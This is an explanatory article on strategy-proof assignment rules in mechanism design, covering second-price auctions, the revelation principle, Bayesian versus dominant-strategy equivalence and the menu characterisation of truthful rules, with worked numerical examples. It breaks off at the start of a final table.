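# Strategy-proof assignment rules: why truthful reporting can be the best strategy when the rule is known

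## Private preferences and a rule announced in advance

A strategy-proof assignment rule decides who gets what so that no participant can gain by misreporting what she wants, whatever the others report. Participants know the rule before they report. The subject belongs to mechanism design, the part of economic theory that studies how rules perform when people have private information and act in their own interest. Since the 1990s, economists have used this theory to write rules for real institutions. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) lists auctions of radio spectrum, the clearinghouse that matches graduates of American medical schools to their first jobs, and systems that place pupils in public schools or swap donated goods among food banks.

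In each case somebody has to make an assignment without knowing what the participants want. Hylland and Zeckhauser, in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, describe the same problem for legislators and committees, students and dormitories, and urban homesteaders and dwellings. The organiser can ask people for their preferences, but the answers change who gets what. A participant therefore has reason to work out which answer serves her best, and a published rule lets her do so. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the background paper to that year's economics prize, quotes Paul Samuelson's view of public goods such as clean air: "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Many published rules do reward false signals, but some avoid this through the way they turn reports into outcomes.

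### Mechanisms, types and reports

Leonid Hurwicz introduced the field's central concept, the *mechanism*, in 1960. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, he defined it as a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed beforehand, assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. The outcome may include payments. In an auction the messages are bids, and in an election they are ballots. Hurwicz used the mechanism as an abstract model of the whole economy. Li quotes his picture of agents who each set dials on a console, with the settings together determining all production and trade. For people who design auctions and school-choice systems, the rule is an actual text that participants can read before they act.

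A participant's *type* is her private information, here what she wants and how much she wants it. In a *direct mechanism*, each participant submits only a *report* of her type, which need not be true. The *assignment rule* is the part of the mechanism that turns reports into an assignment. It does not set payments.

Most of the theory assumes *private values*, meaning that each participant's valuation depends only on her own information. This assumption can fail, as in an example from *Mechanism Design*, a dissertation chapter on the basics of the field, where one bidder knows that the painting on sale is a forgery. The other bidders would care if they knew, so the painting's value to them depends on information that someone else holds.

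Where money is available, theorists usually also assume *quasi-linear utility*, meaning that a participant's utility is the value of what she gets minus what she pays. Someone who values a post at 9 and pays 3 for it has utility 6. Money then serves as what Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* calls a yardstick, because it measures how much a person prefers one thing to another and not only which she prefers. An outcome's *total welfare* is the sum of all participants' values for it, before payments.

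A *strategy* is a plan that pairs each type a participant might have with a message. It is *dominant* if it is at least as good for her as any other strategy, whatever the others do. A direct mechanism is *strategy-proof* if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone. In symbols, write vᵢ for the true valuation of participant i, rᵢ for any other report she might make, and r₋ᵢ for the reports of everybody else. Let f be the assignment rule and pᵢ her payment. Then strategy-proofness requires, for every i, vᵢ, rᵢ and r₋ᵢ,

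vᵢ(f(vᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, r₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ).

The left side is what she ends up with, net of payment, if she reports truthfully, and the right side is the same quantity if she reports rᵢ instead. Both sides use her true valuation vᵢ, since a false report can change what she receives but not how much she likes it. The others' reports are the same on both sides, and the inequality has to hold for every set of reports they could make. If there are no payments, the p terms drop out.

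### Three people and three posts

Suppose an organisation has to assign three people to three posts, X, Y and Z, with one person in each post. The true values each person places on the posts are as follows.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Cal | 6 | 5 | 0 |

There are six possible assignments, and the organisation wants the one with the highest total welfare. It announces that it will collect everyone's values and choose the assignment with the highest reported total, and it asks for no payments.

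| Ana gets | Ben gets | Cal gets | Total, honest reports | Total if Ben reports 20 for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Z | Y | 14 | 14 |
| Z | X | Y | 13 | 25 |
| Y | X | Z | 12 | 24 |
| X | Y | Z | 11 | 11 |
| Y | Z | X | 10 | 10 |
| Z | Y | X | 8 | 8 |

With honest reports, Ana gets X, Cal gets Y and Ben gets Z, for a total of 14. Z is worth nothing to Ben, but he knows the rule. If he reports 20 for X and the other two stay honest, the highest reported total is 25 and he gets X. He still values X at 8, so he gains 8 by lying. Ana falls from 9 to 0, and the true total falls from 14 to 13. Any report above 9 for X would have had the same effect.

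Ben can see that he should exaggerate without knowing Ana's or Cal's values. Raising his figure for X raises the reported totals of the two assignments in which he gets X and leaves the other four unchanged, so it can only move him to his favourite post or make no difference. Reporting 20 is therefore never worse for him than reporting the truth, and it is better for some combinations of the others' reports.

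Ana can reason the same way and take X back by reporting 21. If the organisation caps reports at 20, both will report 20, and the organisation can no longer tell a person who values X at 9 from one who values it at 8. Nisan finds the same failure in an auction that gives an object for free to whoever claims the highest value. Payments can fix the rule for the three posts, but it is easier to see how with a single object for sale.

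### The second-price auction

The most familiar rule charges the winner her own bid, and it also fails to produce honest bids. A bidder who values an object at 40 dollars and wins with a bid of 40 gains nothing, so she will want to bid less and hope to win anyway. How much less depends on what she expects the others to bid. William Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), worked this out for the simple case where every bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and a common upper limit. With N bidders, each does best to bid (N − 1)/N of her value if the others do the same. That is half her value against one rival and four fifths against four.

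Vickrey then proposed that the highest bidder should still win but pay the second-highest bid. Under this rule a bidder can do no better than to bid what the object is worth to her. Li notes that sellers of postage stamps were using the format by 1893, which Vickrey did not know or did not mention.

The table gives the profit of the earlier bidder, whose value is 40, if she bids 30, 40 or 50. Of the other bidders' bids, only the highest affects her.

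| Highest rival bid | She bids 30 | She bids 40 (truth) | She bids 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | wins, 15 | wins, 15 | wins, 15 |
| 35 | loses, 0 | wins, 5 | wins, 5 |
| 45 | loses, 0 | loses, 0 | wins, −5 |
| 55 | loses, 0 | loses, 0 | loses, 0 |

When the highest rival bid is 25, all three bids win and she pays 25 with any of them. Shading her bid to 30 saves her nothing, because the highest rival bid sets the price. When the highest rival bid is 35, a bid of 30 loses her an object she values at 40 and could have bought for 35. When it is 45, a bid of 50 wins, but she pays 5 more than the object is worth to her. When it is 55, all three bids lose.

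The same reasoning holds for any numbers. If she bids below her value, the result changes only when the highest rival bid falls between the two, and she then misses a profitable purchase. Bidding above her value changes the result only when the highest rival bid falls between her value and her bid, and she then buys at a loss. In Vickrey's words, overbidding raises the chance of winning "only under circumstances that would involve him in an unprofitable transaction". If the highest rival bid equals her value, her profit is zero whether she wins or loses.

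*Mechanism Design* reaches the same conclusion by considering a bidder who has seen all the other bids. She can bid above the highest of them, win, and pay that amount, or bid below it and lose. She would choose to win if her value is above that bid and to lose if it is below. Bidding her true value gives the same result, so knowing the other bids would not help her.

Vickrey considered charging the winner a still lower price, the third-highest bid, and found that bidders would then want to bid above their values. Suppose the bidder with a value of 40 faces rival bids of 45 and 30. She loses if she bids truthfully, but if she bids 50, she wins and pays 30.

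### What a participant has to know

To have good reason to report truthfully, a participant needs to know her own value. She also needs to know that the organiser cannot change the rule or depart from it once the reports are in, and that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy under that rule.

An organiser may not follow the announced rule. A seller who reads the bids and adds a false one just below the highest can make the bidder with a value of 40 pay nearly 40. If she had foreseen this, she would have bid less. To prevent such cheating, Vickrey suggested that a trustworthy third party collect and certify the bids. An organiser can also be wrong in telling participants that truthful reporting is their best strategy. Li recounts that the National Resident Matching Program, the clearinghouse for American medical graduates, once told students that they could do no better than to rank hospitals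 truthfully, when its algorithm gave applicants no such guarantee. Google made a similar false claim about its early auctions for internet advertising. Li believes both claims were honest mistakes.

Strictly speaking, participants do not have to see the whole rule. In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) use cryptographic proofs to let an organiser commit to a hidden rule, prove that truthful reporting is in the participants' interest, and prove afterwards that the outcome followed from the rule. The guarantee relies on standard assumptions about which computations are too hard to carry out. Organisers usually publish the rule to give participants both assurances, but publication also reveals information that an organiser may prefer to keep private, such as a seller's costs.

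The list of things a participant can ignore is longer. The table of bids records only the highest rival bid, not the reason for it. A rival may have bid 45 because the object is worth 45 to him, because he misread the instructions, or because he has odd beliefs about the other bidders. Her truthful bid is best in every case, so she doesn't need to know the others' preferences or beliefs, or assume that they are rational. Vickrey counted this among the main advantages of his auction. Where winners pay their own bids, bidders have to study the whole market, including what rivals think the article is worth and how they will bid. In the second-price auction, he wrote, each bidder can concentrate on her own appraisal "at a considerable saving in mental strain".

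Li gives an example of how much guessing other rules can require. A buyer and a seller name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. The seller's best price depends on what the buyer will offer, which depends on what the buyer believes about the seller's cost and about the seller's beliefs about the buyer's value, and so on without end. In theory, bidders in a second-price auction don't need to do any of this guessing, but whether real bidders recognize that is an empirical question.

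### Dominance and equilibrium

Game theorists also use less demanding conditions, which rely on more assumptions about the other participants. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each participant's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Truthful reporting is *Bayesian incentive compatible* if it is best on average given a participant's beliefs about the others' types, assuming that they report truthfully. In an *ex post equilibrium*, each participant's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies whatever types the others have. Beliefs about types then don't matter, but a participant still has to trust the others to follow their strategies.

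With private values, a participant no longer needs to trust even that her rivals report honestly. Bergemann and Morris (2005) state in *Robust mechanism design* that in such settings implementing a goal in ex post equilibrium is equivalent to implementing it in dominant strategies. For a direct mechanism, this is because any report a rival might send is the honest report of some type. If truth is her best answer to honest rivals of every possible type, it is therefore her best answer to every possible set of reports. Without private values the argument fails, because a rival's actual type affects what the outcome is worth to her, and a rival who lies has a type that differs from his report.

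Nash equilibrium alone guarantees much less. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value the object at 40 and 30. The bidder with the value of 30 bids 50, and the other bids 0. The bidder who values the object less wins it and pays nothing. The loser could win only by bidding above 50 and paying 50, at a loss of 10, and the winner has no reason to change, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The lecture notes *Sealed-bid Auctions* give the general condition for equilibrium when everyone knows everyone's value, which is that the winner's bid must be at least as high as every rival's value and every rival's bid must be no higher than the winner's value. Truthful bidding meets this condition, but so do many other combinations of bids.

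The truthful equilibrium is a better prediction than the perverse one because truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. A bid of 40 is a good response to a rival bid of either 50 or 20, whereas the loser's bid of 0 is a good response only to the bid of 50. A seller can also rule out the perverse equilibria with a reserve price, a floor below which the seller will not sell. *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (2004) shows that any effective reserve price leaves a single equilibrium when there are three or more bidders with independent private values.

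### Indifference and coalitions

Dominance as defined here requires only that truth be at least as good as every alternative. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Dominant Strategies*, call this very weak dominance. One strategy *weakly* dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better, and *strictly* dominates it if it is better against everything the others might do.

Truthful bidding in a second-price auction is weakly dominant. *Sealed-bid Auctions* proves that every untruthful bid does worse than the truthful one against some rival bids. Truthful bidding is not strictly dominant, since bids of 30, 40 and 50 all win and pay 25 against a rival bid of 25. Under a rule that ignores reports and always gives Ana post X, truthful reporting is only very weakly dominant, because lying and telling the truth lead to the same outcome.

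Indifference of this sort matters when the organiser wants the information for its own sake. Canetti and colleagues retell the story of Goethe's offer to his publisher. Goethe left a secret reserve price for a poem with his lawyer and asked the publisher for a bid. If the bid reached the reserve, the publisher would get the work and pay the reserve, so he could do no better than to bid what the poem was worth to him. Goethe hoped to learn that figure. The lawyer leaked the reserve, however, and the publisher could then bid exactly that amount. A truthful bid would have cost him no more, but it no longer gave him any advantage, and Goethe could learn from a bid at the reserve only that the poem was worth at least that much to the publisher.

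Coalitions are a more serious gap. The strategy-proofness inequality holds everybody else's report fixed, so it rules out gains from one person's false report but not from several people changing their reports together. Suppose three bidders value an object at 40, 35 and 10. If they bid honestly, the first wins at a price of 35, for a profit of 5. If the second agrees to bid 0, the price drops to 10 and the first bidder's profit rises to 30. The first can then pay the second 10, leaving both better off. Neither could have gained by a false bid alone, so the scheme does not contradict the dominance of truthful bidding. Vickrey's argument for truthful bidding expressly assumes that there is no collusion.

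How much protection a rule offers depends on what the coalition can do. Li calls a mechanism *weakly group strategy-proof* if no coalition can deviate so that every member strictly benefits. The second-price auction meets this standard if bidders cannot pay one another, because a bidder who stands aside gets nothing for it. It fails if they can. Far fewer rules offer stronger protection. *Eliciting Preferences to Assign Positions and Compensation*, which studies rules that give each person a job and some money, finds many strategy-proof rules when there are many people and many jobs. Requiring resistance to coalitions as well leaves only rules no more complex than those for exchanging houses without money. Essentially the only rules that withstand bribes are constant ones, which give the same result whatever people report.

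## The revelation principle

A mechanism can use messages of any kind, not just reports of participants' types. The *revelation principle* narrows an organiser's search for a strategy-proof rule to direct mechanisms, in which participants report their types and truth is the best strategy. The dominant-strategy form of the principle is that if every participant has a dominant strategy in some mechanism, there is a strategy-proof direct mechanism with the same outcome, including payments, for every combination of types.

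Suppose that in an auction each bidder submits a number, the highest number wins, and the winner pays twice the second-highest number. A bidder who values the object at 40 wants to win whenever the highest rival number is below 20. If she submits 20, she wins in exactly those cases, so submitting half of one's value is a dominant strategy. The organiser could instead ask bidders for their values and halve them. The winner would then pay twice half of the second-highest report, which equals the second-highest report, so the direct version of this auction is the second-price auction.

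### The proof

The general argument follows the same pattern. Let g be the outcome rule of the old mechanism, and let sᵢ(vᵢ) be the message that participant i's dominant strategy prescribes when her type is vᵢ.

1. The organiser asks all participants for their types and receives the reports r₁, …, rₙ.
2. For each participant, the organiser works out the message she would have sent if her report were true, and applies the old rule to these messages. The new mechanism is h(r₁, …, rₙ) = g(s₁(r₁), …, sₙ(rₙ)).
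3. Suppose participant i could gain by reporting rᵢ instead of her true type vᵢ when the others report r₋ᵢ. She would then prefer g(sᵢ(rᵢ), s₋ᵢ(r₋ᵢ)) to g(sᵢ(vᵢ), s₋ᵢ(r₋ᵢ)).
4. In the old mechanism she could have chosen between the same two outcomes, by sending sᵢ(rᵢ) or sᵢ(vᵢ) while the others sent s₋ᵢ(r₋ᵢ). Her preference for the first would mean that sᵢ was not a dominant strategy, which contradicts the starting assumption. No lie can therefore be profitable.

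*Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle* (badger, 2014) describes the organiser as playing "in proxy" for the participants. A participant has no reason to mislead a proxy who will do what she would have done herself.

Step 4 requires each participant's old message to depend only on her own type. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, stresses this condition, which can fail in a Nash equilibrium between people who know one another's types. Ana's equilibrium message may then depend on Ben's type. If Ben lies about his type, an organiser who computes everyone's equilibrium messages will change Ana's message as well as his. Ben could not change Ana's message by himself in the old mechanism, so he may gain from lying even though he could not gain from any deviation before.

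The principle is most useful for proving that something is impossible. If no strategy-proof direct mechanism achieves a goal, then no mechanism achieves it in dominant strategies, however complex its messages.

### The first-price auction

The Bayesian version of the principle starts from a weaker solution, the *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which each participant's strategy is best on average, given the others' strategies and her beliefs about their types. The organiser can construct a Bayesian incentive compatible direct mechanism with the same outcomes as any such equilibrium. The proof is the same, with average utility in place of utility against each set of messages.

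The first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid, is the standard example. Suppose two bidders have independent values, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the rival bids half his value, his bid is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so a bid of b beats it with probability 2b. A bidder with value v who bids b then has an average profit of 2b(v − b), which is largest at b = v/2. Each bidder therefore does best by bidding half her value if the other does the same, which is Vickrey's result for a single rival.

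In the direct version, bidders report their values to the organiser, who halves each report. The highest report wins, and the winner pays the halved amount. Against an honest rival, a report of r wins with probability r, so a bidder with value v makes an average profit of r(v − r/2), which is largest at r = v. The figures for a bidder with a value of 0.8 are as follows.

| Report | Chance of winning | Price if she wins | Profit if she wins | Average profit |
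|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.315 |
| 0.8 (truth) | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.320 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.315 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.300 |

Truthful reporting is best on average, but it is not a dominant strategy. If she knew her rival had reported 0.3, she would report just above 0.3, win at a price of about 0.15 and make a profit of about 0.65 instead of 0.40. If she knew he had reported 0.9, she would exaggerate her value and report 0.91, winning the object for 0.455, whereas she would lose it by reporting truthfully. She reports honestly only because she doesn't know his report and has the right beliefs about it.

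Theorists often work in the opposite direction, finding the best truthful direct mechanism and then, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences puts it, "translat[ing] back" to a more realistic one. In badger's example, two housemates, Jack and Jill, must decide whether to paint a room for 300 dollars. Each values the painted room at somewhere between 0 and 300 dollars, with every amount equally likely. They want to cover the bill themselves, and neither should expect to lose by taking part. Under the best Bayesian incentive compatible rule, they paint the room if their values add up to more than 375 dollars. Each then pays 150 dollars, and the one with the higher value gives the other a third of the difference between their values.

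That rule is not an obvious one, but it has a more natural counterpart. Jack and Jill each write down a bid, paint the room if the bids total more than 300 dollars, and split any excess equally between them as a refund. In equilibrium, each bids two thirds of his or her value plus 25 dollars. If Jack's value is 240 and Jill's is 180, they bid 185 and 145, and after splitting the excess of 30 they pay 170 and 130. The direct rule gives the same payments. Both rules leave the room unpainted when the values total between 300 and 375, even though painting it would be worthwhile. By the revelation principle, no other bidding procedure can do better on average under the same constraints.

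### Limits of the principle

The principle preserves outcomes, including bad ones. If the earlier auction, which gives an object for free to whoever claims the highest value, caps claims at 20 and breaks ties by lot, everyone who wants the object claims 20. In the direct version, the organiser treats every positive report as a claim of 20 and draws lots. Truthful reporting is now a dominant strategy, but only because the size of a positive report makes no difference, and the object still goes to a random bidder.

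Strict dominance can disappear when a mechanism is converted to its direct version. Suppose a seller offers an object at 30 and asks the buyer to say yes or no. For a buyer with a value of 40, yes is strictly better than no. In the direct version, the seller asks for her value and sells to her at 30 if she reports more than 30. She now does equally well by reporting 50 or her true value of 40.

This example also shows why the organiser must be able to commit to the rule. The seller learns from a yes only that the buyer's value is at least 30, but learns from an honest report that it is 40. A seller who could still change the price would use the honest report to raise it, like the seller who adds a false bid to a second-price auction. Organisers may also prefer an indirect mechanism because, as badger notes, full types can be too complex to communicate, or participants may want to keep them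 private.

The direct version can also have bad equilibria that the original mechanism lacked. The proof shows that truthful reporting is an equilibrium but does not rule out others. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) gave this warning in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, where they set out the general construction of an "equivalent direct mechanism".

*Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that adding a message to a direct mechanism can remove an unwanted equilibrium. In its simplest example, two participants each have one of two equally likely types and report one of two labels. Each gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one of them lies. Both telling the truth is an equilibrium, but so is both lying, and the organiser prefers the truth. Whitmeyer adds a third message for each participant, with payoffs that make it better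 than lying whatever the other does. Once neither participant will lie, truth is better than the third message, so truth is the only equilibrium left. A direct mechanism cannot include the third message because it allows only one report for each type. Every direct mechanism that can achieve the organiser's best result in this example also has the lying equilibrium.

Whitmeyer concludes that the revelation principle is a "principle of optimism". It holds in every environment only if the organiser judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium. His example relies on truthful reporting not being a dominant strategy, since each participant wants to lie if the other does.

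Payments can remove the bad equilibria. Whitmeyer proves that, with private values, independent types and quasi-linear utility, an organiser can adjust the payments of a direct mechanism so that truthful reporting is the only equilibrium, at an arbitrarily small cost. The adjustments average zero for a participant whose rivals are honest, and they matter only when somebody lies. However, the proof makes them large enough to outweigh everything else at stake, so it does not cover participants with limited budgets.

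### Organisers who do not know the distribution

Halving the reports in the first-price auction works only if there are two bidders with uniformly distributed values. If high values are more common, so that a rival's value lies below x with probability x² instead of x, bidders who know this will bid two thirds of their values in an ordinary first-price auction. The object still goes to the bidder who values it most. But if the organiser of the direct version keeps halving reports, bidders will report falsely. Against an honest rival, a bidder with a value of 0.6 does best to report 0.8, which the organiser converts into a bid of 0.4. The organiser must therefore change the direct version when the distribution changes, while the rules of the ordinary auction can stay the same because bidders adjust their own bids.

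In *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Hartline (2026) finds that the revelation principle does not hold when one mechanism has to perform well under many distributions that the participants know and the organiser does not. An organiser who only wants the bidder with the highest value to win can still use the second-price auction, which is truthful under every distribution. In other problems, requiring truthful reports makes the mechanism perform worse.

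For each possible distribution, Hartline compares a mechanism's performance with that of the best mechanism an organiser could have designed knowing that distribution. The lowest of these ratios is the mechanism's guarantee. The *revelation gap* is the share of the best possible guarantee that the organiser loses by using only mechanisms in which people truthfully report their types. If the best guarantee were 0.8 and the best truthful one 0.6, the gap would be 0.25. Feng and Hartline introduced the term in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)* (2018). Hartline's review gives results for three problems.

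| Problem | Best truthful guarantee | Best guarantee of any mechanism | Revelation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade between one buyer and one seller | 0 | at least 0.5 | 1 |
| Allocating an object among bidders with equal, known budgets | 0.37 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 to 0.63 |
| Pricing an object after seeing one sample value | 0.644 to 0.648 | 0.772 to 0.931 | 0.16 to 0.31 |

In trade between a buyer and a seller, the organiser can pick one of them at random to name a take-it-or-leave-it price. The proposer does at least as well as under any other mechanism, including the one that is best for the pair. Each proposes half the time, so together they get, on average, at least half of the gains from trade that the best mechanism would produce.

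A truthful rule cannot guarantee any fixed fraction if either trader may refuse and the organiser adds no money. The rule must be truthful under every distribution, including those that put all the probability on a single pair of types, so it is strategy-proof. Suppose it always gives a worthwhile trade at least some probability ρ, and this probability is exactly ρ when the seller's cost is 2 and the buyer's value is 10. The buyer could report a value just above 2. She would still trade with probability at least ρ, at a price no higher than her report, for an average gain of nearly 8ρ. By the same argument, the seller could gain nearly 8ρ by reporting a cost just below 10. Telling the truth must be at least as good for each of them, so together they must receive 16ρ. But the trade produces only 8ρ on average, so ρ must be zero.

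In the budget problem, the organiser wants to give the object to the bidder who values it most but cannot pay money out. An *all-pay auction*, in which every bidder pays her bid and the highest bidder wins, achieves the best possible result without the organiser knowing the distribution, provided the distribution meets a regularity condition. The loss from requiring truthful reporting in this problem could be as small as one per cent.

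In the pricing problem, the seller has seen one sample from the distribution that the buyer's value is drawn from, which again meets a regularity condition. The seller sets a price of 0.824 times the sample, but the buyer has to accept or refuse before she learns the sample. She knows the distribution, so she accepts if her value is at least 0.824 times the distribution's average. Her decision depends on her knowledge of the distribution, which the seller lacks and which a report of her value alone would not have conveyed.

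An organiser might also ask participants for the distribution. If several of them know it, the organiser can check their answers against one another, and Hartline cites earlier work in which such schemes perform as well as if the organiser had known the distribution. He regards these results as a sign that the model permits too much, not as practical advice. Whitmeyer proves that if a report includes the distribution as well as the participant's type, the revelation principle holds again for an organiser who assumes that participants will play the best equilibrium. The size of the gap therefore depends on what the organiser can reasonably ask people to report.

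In some problems, requiring a dominant-strategy mechanism may not reduce what the designer can achieve. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (2026) states the condition for a seller who wants the highest guaranteed revenue. For each possible distribution, there is a maximum revenue that a Bayesian mechanism can earn. No mechanism can guarantee more than the lowest of these maximum revenues. If a strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee that amount, no other mechanism can guarantee the seller more.

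### From Bayesian truthfulness to dominance

When the organiser does know the distribution, the second-price auction is an exact strategy-proof counterpart to the direct version of the first-price auction. A bidder with a value of 0.8 wins with probability 0.8 in both. If she wins, she pays 0.4 in the direct version. In the second-price auction she pays her rival's value, which averages 0.4 when it is below 0.8. Her average profit is 0.32 under both rules, but in the second-price auction she doesn't need correct beliefs about her rival.

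In *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013) showed that, under certain conditions, every Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism has a strategy-proof counterpart that gives each type of each participant the same average utility and produces the same average total welfare. The conditions are private values, independent types that consist of a single number, and utility that is linear in that number. Their result extends one by Manelli and Vincent for auctions of a single object.

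The counterpart may assign things differently in particular cases. In one example, two bidders each have a low or a high value with equal probability, and the organiser sometimes keeps the object. The table gives one bidder's chance of getting the object.

| | Rival's value is low | Rival's value is high |
|---|---|---|
| Her value is low | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Her value is high | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Her average chance is 3/8 whichever value she has. With suitable payments, this is enough for Bayesian truthfulness, which requires only that her average chance not fall as her value rises. Dominance requires that her chance not fall against any report by the rival, and this rule fails because her chance falls from 1/2 to 1/4 when the rival reports a low value. Replacing all four entries with 3/8 removes the fall and leaves every average unchanged. The general proof takes the rule with the smallest sum of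 squares among all assignment rules with the same averages, and shows that under it an agent's chance never falls as her value rises, whatever the others report.

The theorem preserves only averages. Jack and Jill's values satisfy its assumptions, so their rule has a strategy-proof counterpart with the same average utilities. But the counterpart collects 300 dollars only on average, so it would sometimes leave part of the painter's bill unpaid. This is compatible with the result in badger that the best strategy-proof rule that always covers the bill is a cruder one, in which they paint the room only if both values exceed 150 and then split the cost equally.

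Gershkov and colleagues also found examples showing that if any one of their assumptions fails, a Bayesian mechanism may have no strategy-proof counterpart. For instance, if each bidder's value depends on what the others know, a Bayesian mechanism can produce higher total welfare than any strategy-proof one.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, established exactly which preferences guarantee a counterpart. He fixes a finite list of types and a finite list of prizes, and lets everything else vary, including the number of participants and the probabilities of their independent types. A counterpart always exists if and only if the utility of type t from prize x has the form

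u(t, x) = M(t)f(x) + m(t) + g(x).

The term m(t) is the same for every prize and g(x) is the same for every type, so neither makes types differ in how they compare prizes. Those differences come only from M(t), a single number for each type, which is multiplied by a weight f(x) that depends on the prize. Every utility function has this form when there are only two prizes, such as getting an object or not getting it, or only two types.

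The three posts from the earlier example do not satisfy the condition if a participant can have the values of Ana, Ben or Cal. Relative to Z, Ben values X one unit less than Ana does and Y two units less, while Cal values X three units less than Ana does and Y one unit more. If one index explained both comparisons, Cal's differences from Ana would be a multiple of Ben's, and they are not. With at least three types and three prizes, almost all utility functions violate the condition.

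The loss can be substantial. Whitmeyer gives an example with two participants, three types and three alternatives in which a Bayesian mechanism produces an average total welfare of 2/3, while any strategy-proof mechanism that gives every type the same average utility produces at most 5/9. Some Bayesian mechanisms for assigning posts may still have a strategy-proof counterpart, but the organiser can no longer assume that one exists.

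### Gibbard, Myerson and Burkov

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the principle in 1973. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), he studied whether any voting system can prevent strategic voting. His argument covered procedures with any kind of message, not only ballots that list preferences. Several researchers, including Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), then independently extended the principle to Bayesian equilibrium. Roger Myerson circulated *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem* as a working paper in July 1977, published it in 1979, and went on to develop the principle in its most general form.

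In 1969 Vladimir Burkov, of the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, had already formulated a related idea, the *fair play principle*, for organisations in which a central body assigns plans to subordinate units that know more than it does about their own capabilities. The centre should give each unit the plan that is best for that unit according to its reported preferences, so that the unit has no reason to distort its report.

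Novikov, whose theory of control in organisations builds on Burkov's work, finds three main differences between the two principles. Burkov's school usually judges a mechanism by the result it guarantees whatever the unknown quantities turn out to be, whereas the Bayesian theory uses an average over a known distribution. Burkov's units also choose what to do after they receive their plans, so a good mechanism must make them carry out the plans as well as report honestly. Finally, the school has proved less about optimality. With a single unit, some fair play mechanism always does at least as well as any other planning mechanism. With several units, the school has proved this only for particular classes, such as mechanisms for allocating resources. In general, each unit's equilibrium message may depend on the other units' types, and the proxy argument then fails.

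The fair play principle is therefore older than Gibbard's paper, but it is not an earlier version of the revelation principle, because it recommends a way to choose plans, while the revelation principle concerns every mechanism an organiser could devise. Novikov treats the two as parallel discoveries by schools that did not cite each other. In 1985, Burkov and Enaleev showed that fair play makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy exactly when the centre chooses each unit's plan from a set that the unit's own report cannot change.

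## Why truth can be dominant: a menu one's own report cannot change

A participant's *menu* is the list of everything she could obtain by varying her own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A rule is strategy-proof exactly when it always gives each participant an item that is best on her menu according to her report. Burkov and Enaleev (1985) found this condition for the assignment of plans in *Optimality of the principle of open control*, but it holds for strategy-proof rules in general.

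In symbols, write fᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) for what participant i receives. Her menu is then

Mᵢ(r₋ᵢ) = { fᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ) : rᵢ is any report she could make }.

Other authors call the menu an option set, a budget set or a feasible set (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025, *Power and freedom in mechanisms*). Ana's menu lists only the parts of each outcome that matter to her. If she doesn't care who gets the other two posts, her menu is a list of posts, not of complete assignments.

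Suppose a committee of three decides by majority whether to adopt a proposal. If the other two members disagree, the third member's menu contains adoption and rejection, and the rule gives her the one she votes for. If the other two agree, her menu has only one item and her vote makes no difference. In both cases an honest vote gets her the best item on her menu, so honest voting is a dominant strategy.

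### The proof

Each direction takes a few lines.

1. Suppose the rule always gives her the best item on her menu according to her report. If she reports truthfully, she gets the item she really likes best. If she lies while the others' reports stay the same, she can only get some item from the same menu. Lying therefore cannot help her.
2. Suppose instead that for some report rᵢ the rule gives her item a, although her menu contains an item b that rᵢ ranks higher. Since b is on the menu, some other report would have brought it. A participant whose true preferences are rᵢ gains by sending that other report, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

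A participant's report cannot change her menu under any rule, because the menu already includes the result of every report she could make. Unlike other rules, a strategy-proof rule always gives her the option on the menu that her report ranks highest, so a false report can only mislead the organiser about which option she prefers.

### Menus with prices

When the rule also sets payments, each item on the menu comes with a price. Nisan divides the condition into two parts.

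The first is that two reports that get a participant the same thing must have the same price. Suppose that, with the others' reports fixed, one report gets Ana post X for 5 and another gets it for 3. If her true report is the one that costs 5, she will send the other and save 2.

The second is that the rule must choose the thing that leaves her best off at these prices. If pₐ(r₋ᵢ) is the price of a, an honest report vᵢ must bring her an item that maximises

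vᵢ(a) − pₐ(r₋ᵢ)

over everything on her menu. Her report may therefore decide what she gets, but not the price of getting it. The others' reports may affect that price, and different participants may face different prices for the same thing.

The table applies this test to rules from the earlier examples. In the three auctions, the bidder values the object at 40 and bids are in whole dollars.

| Rule | Others' reports | Menu | Truth brings | Best item |
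|---|---|---|---|---|
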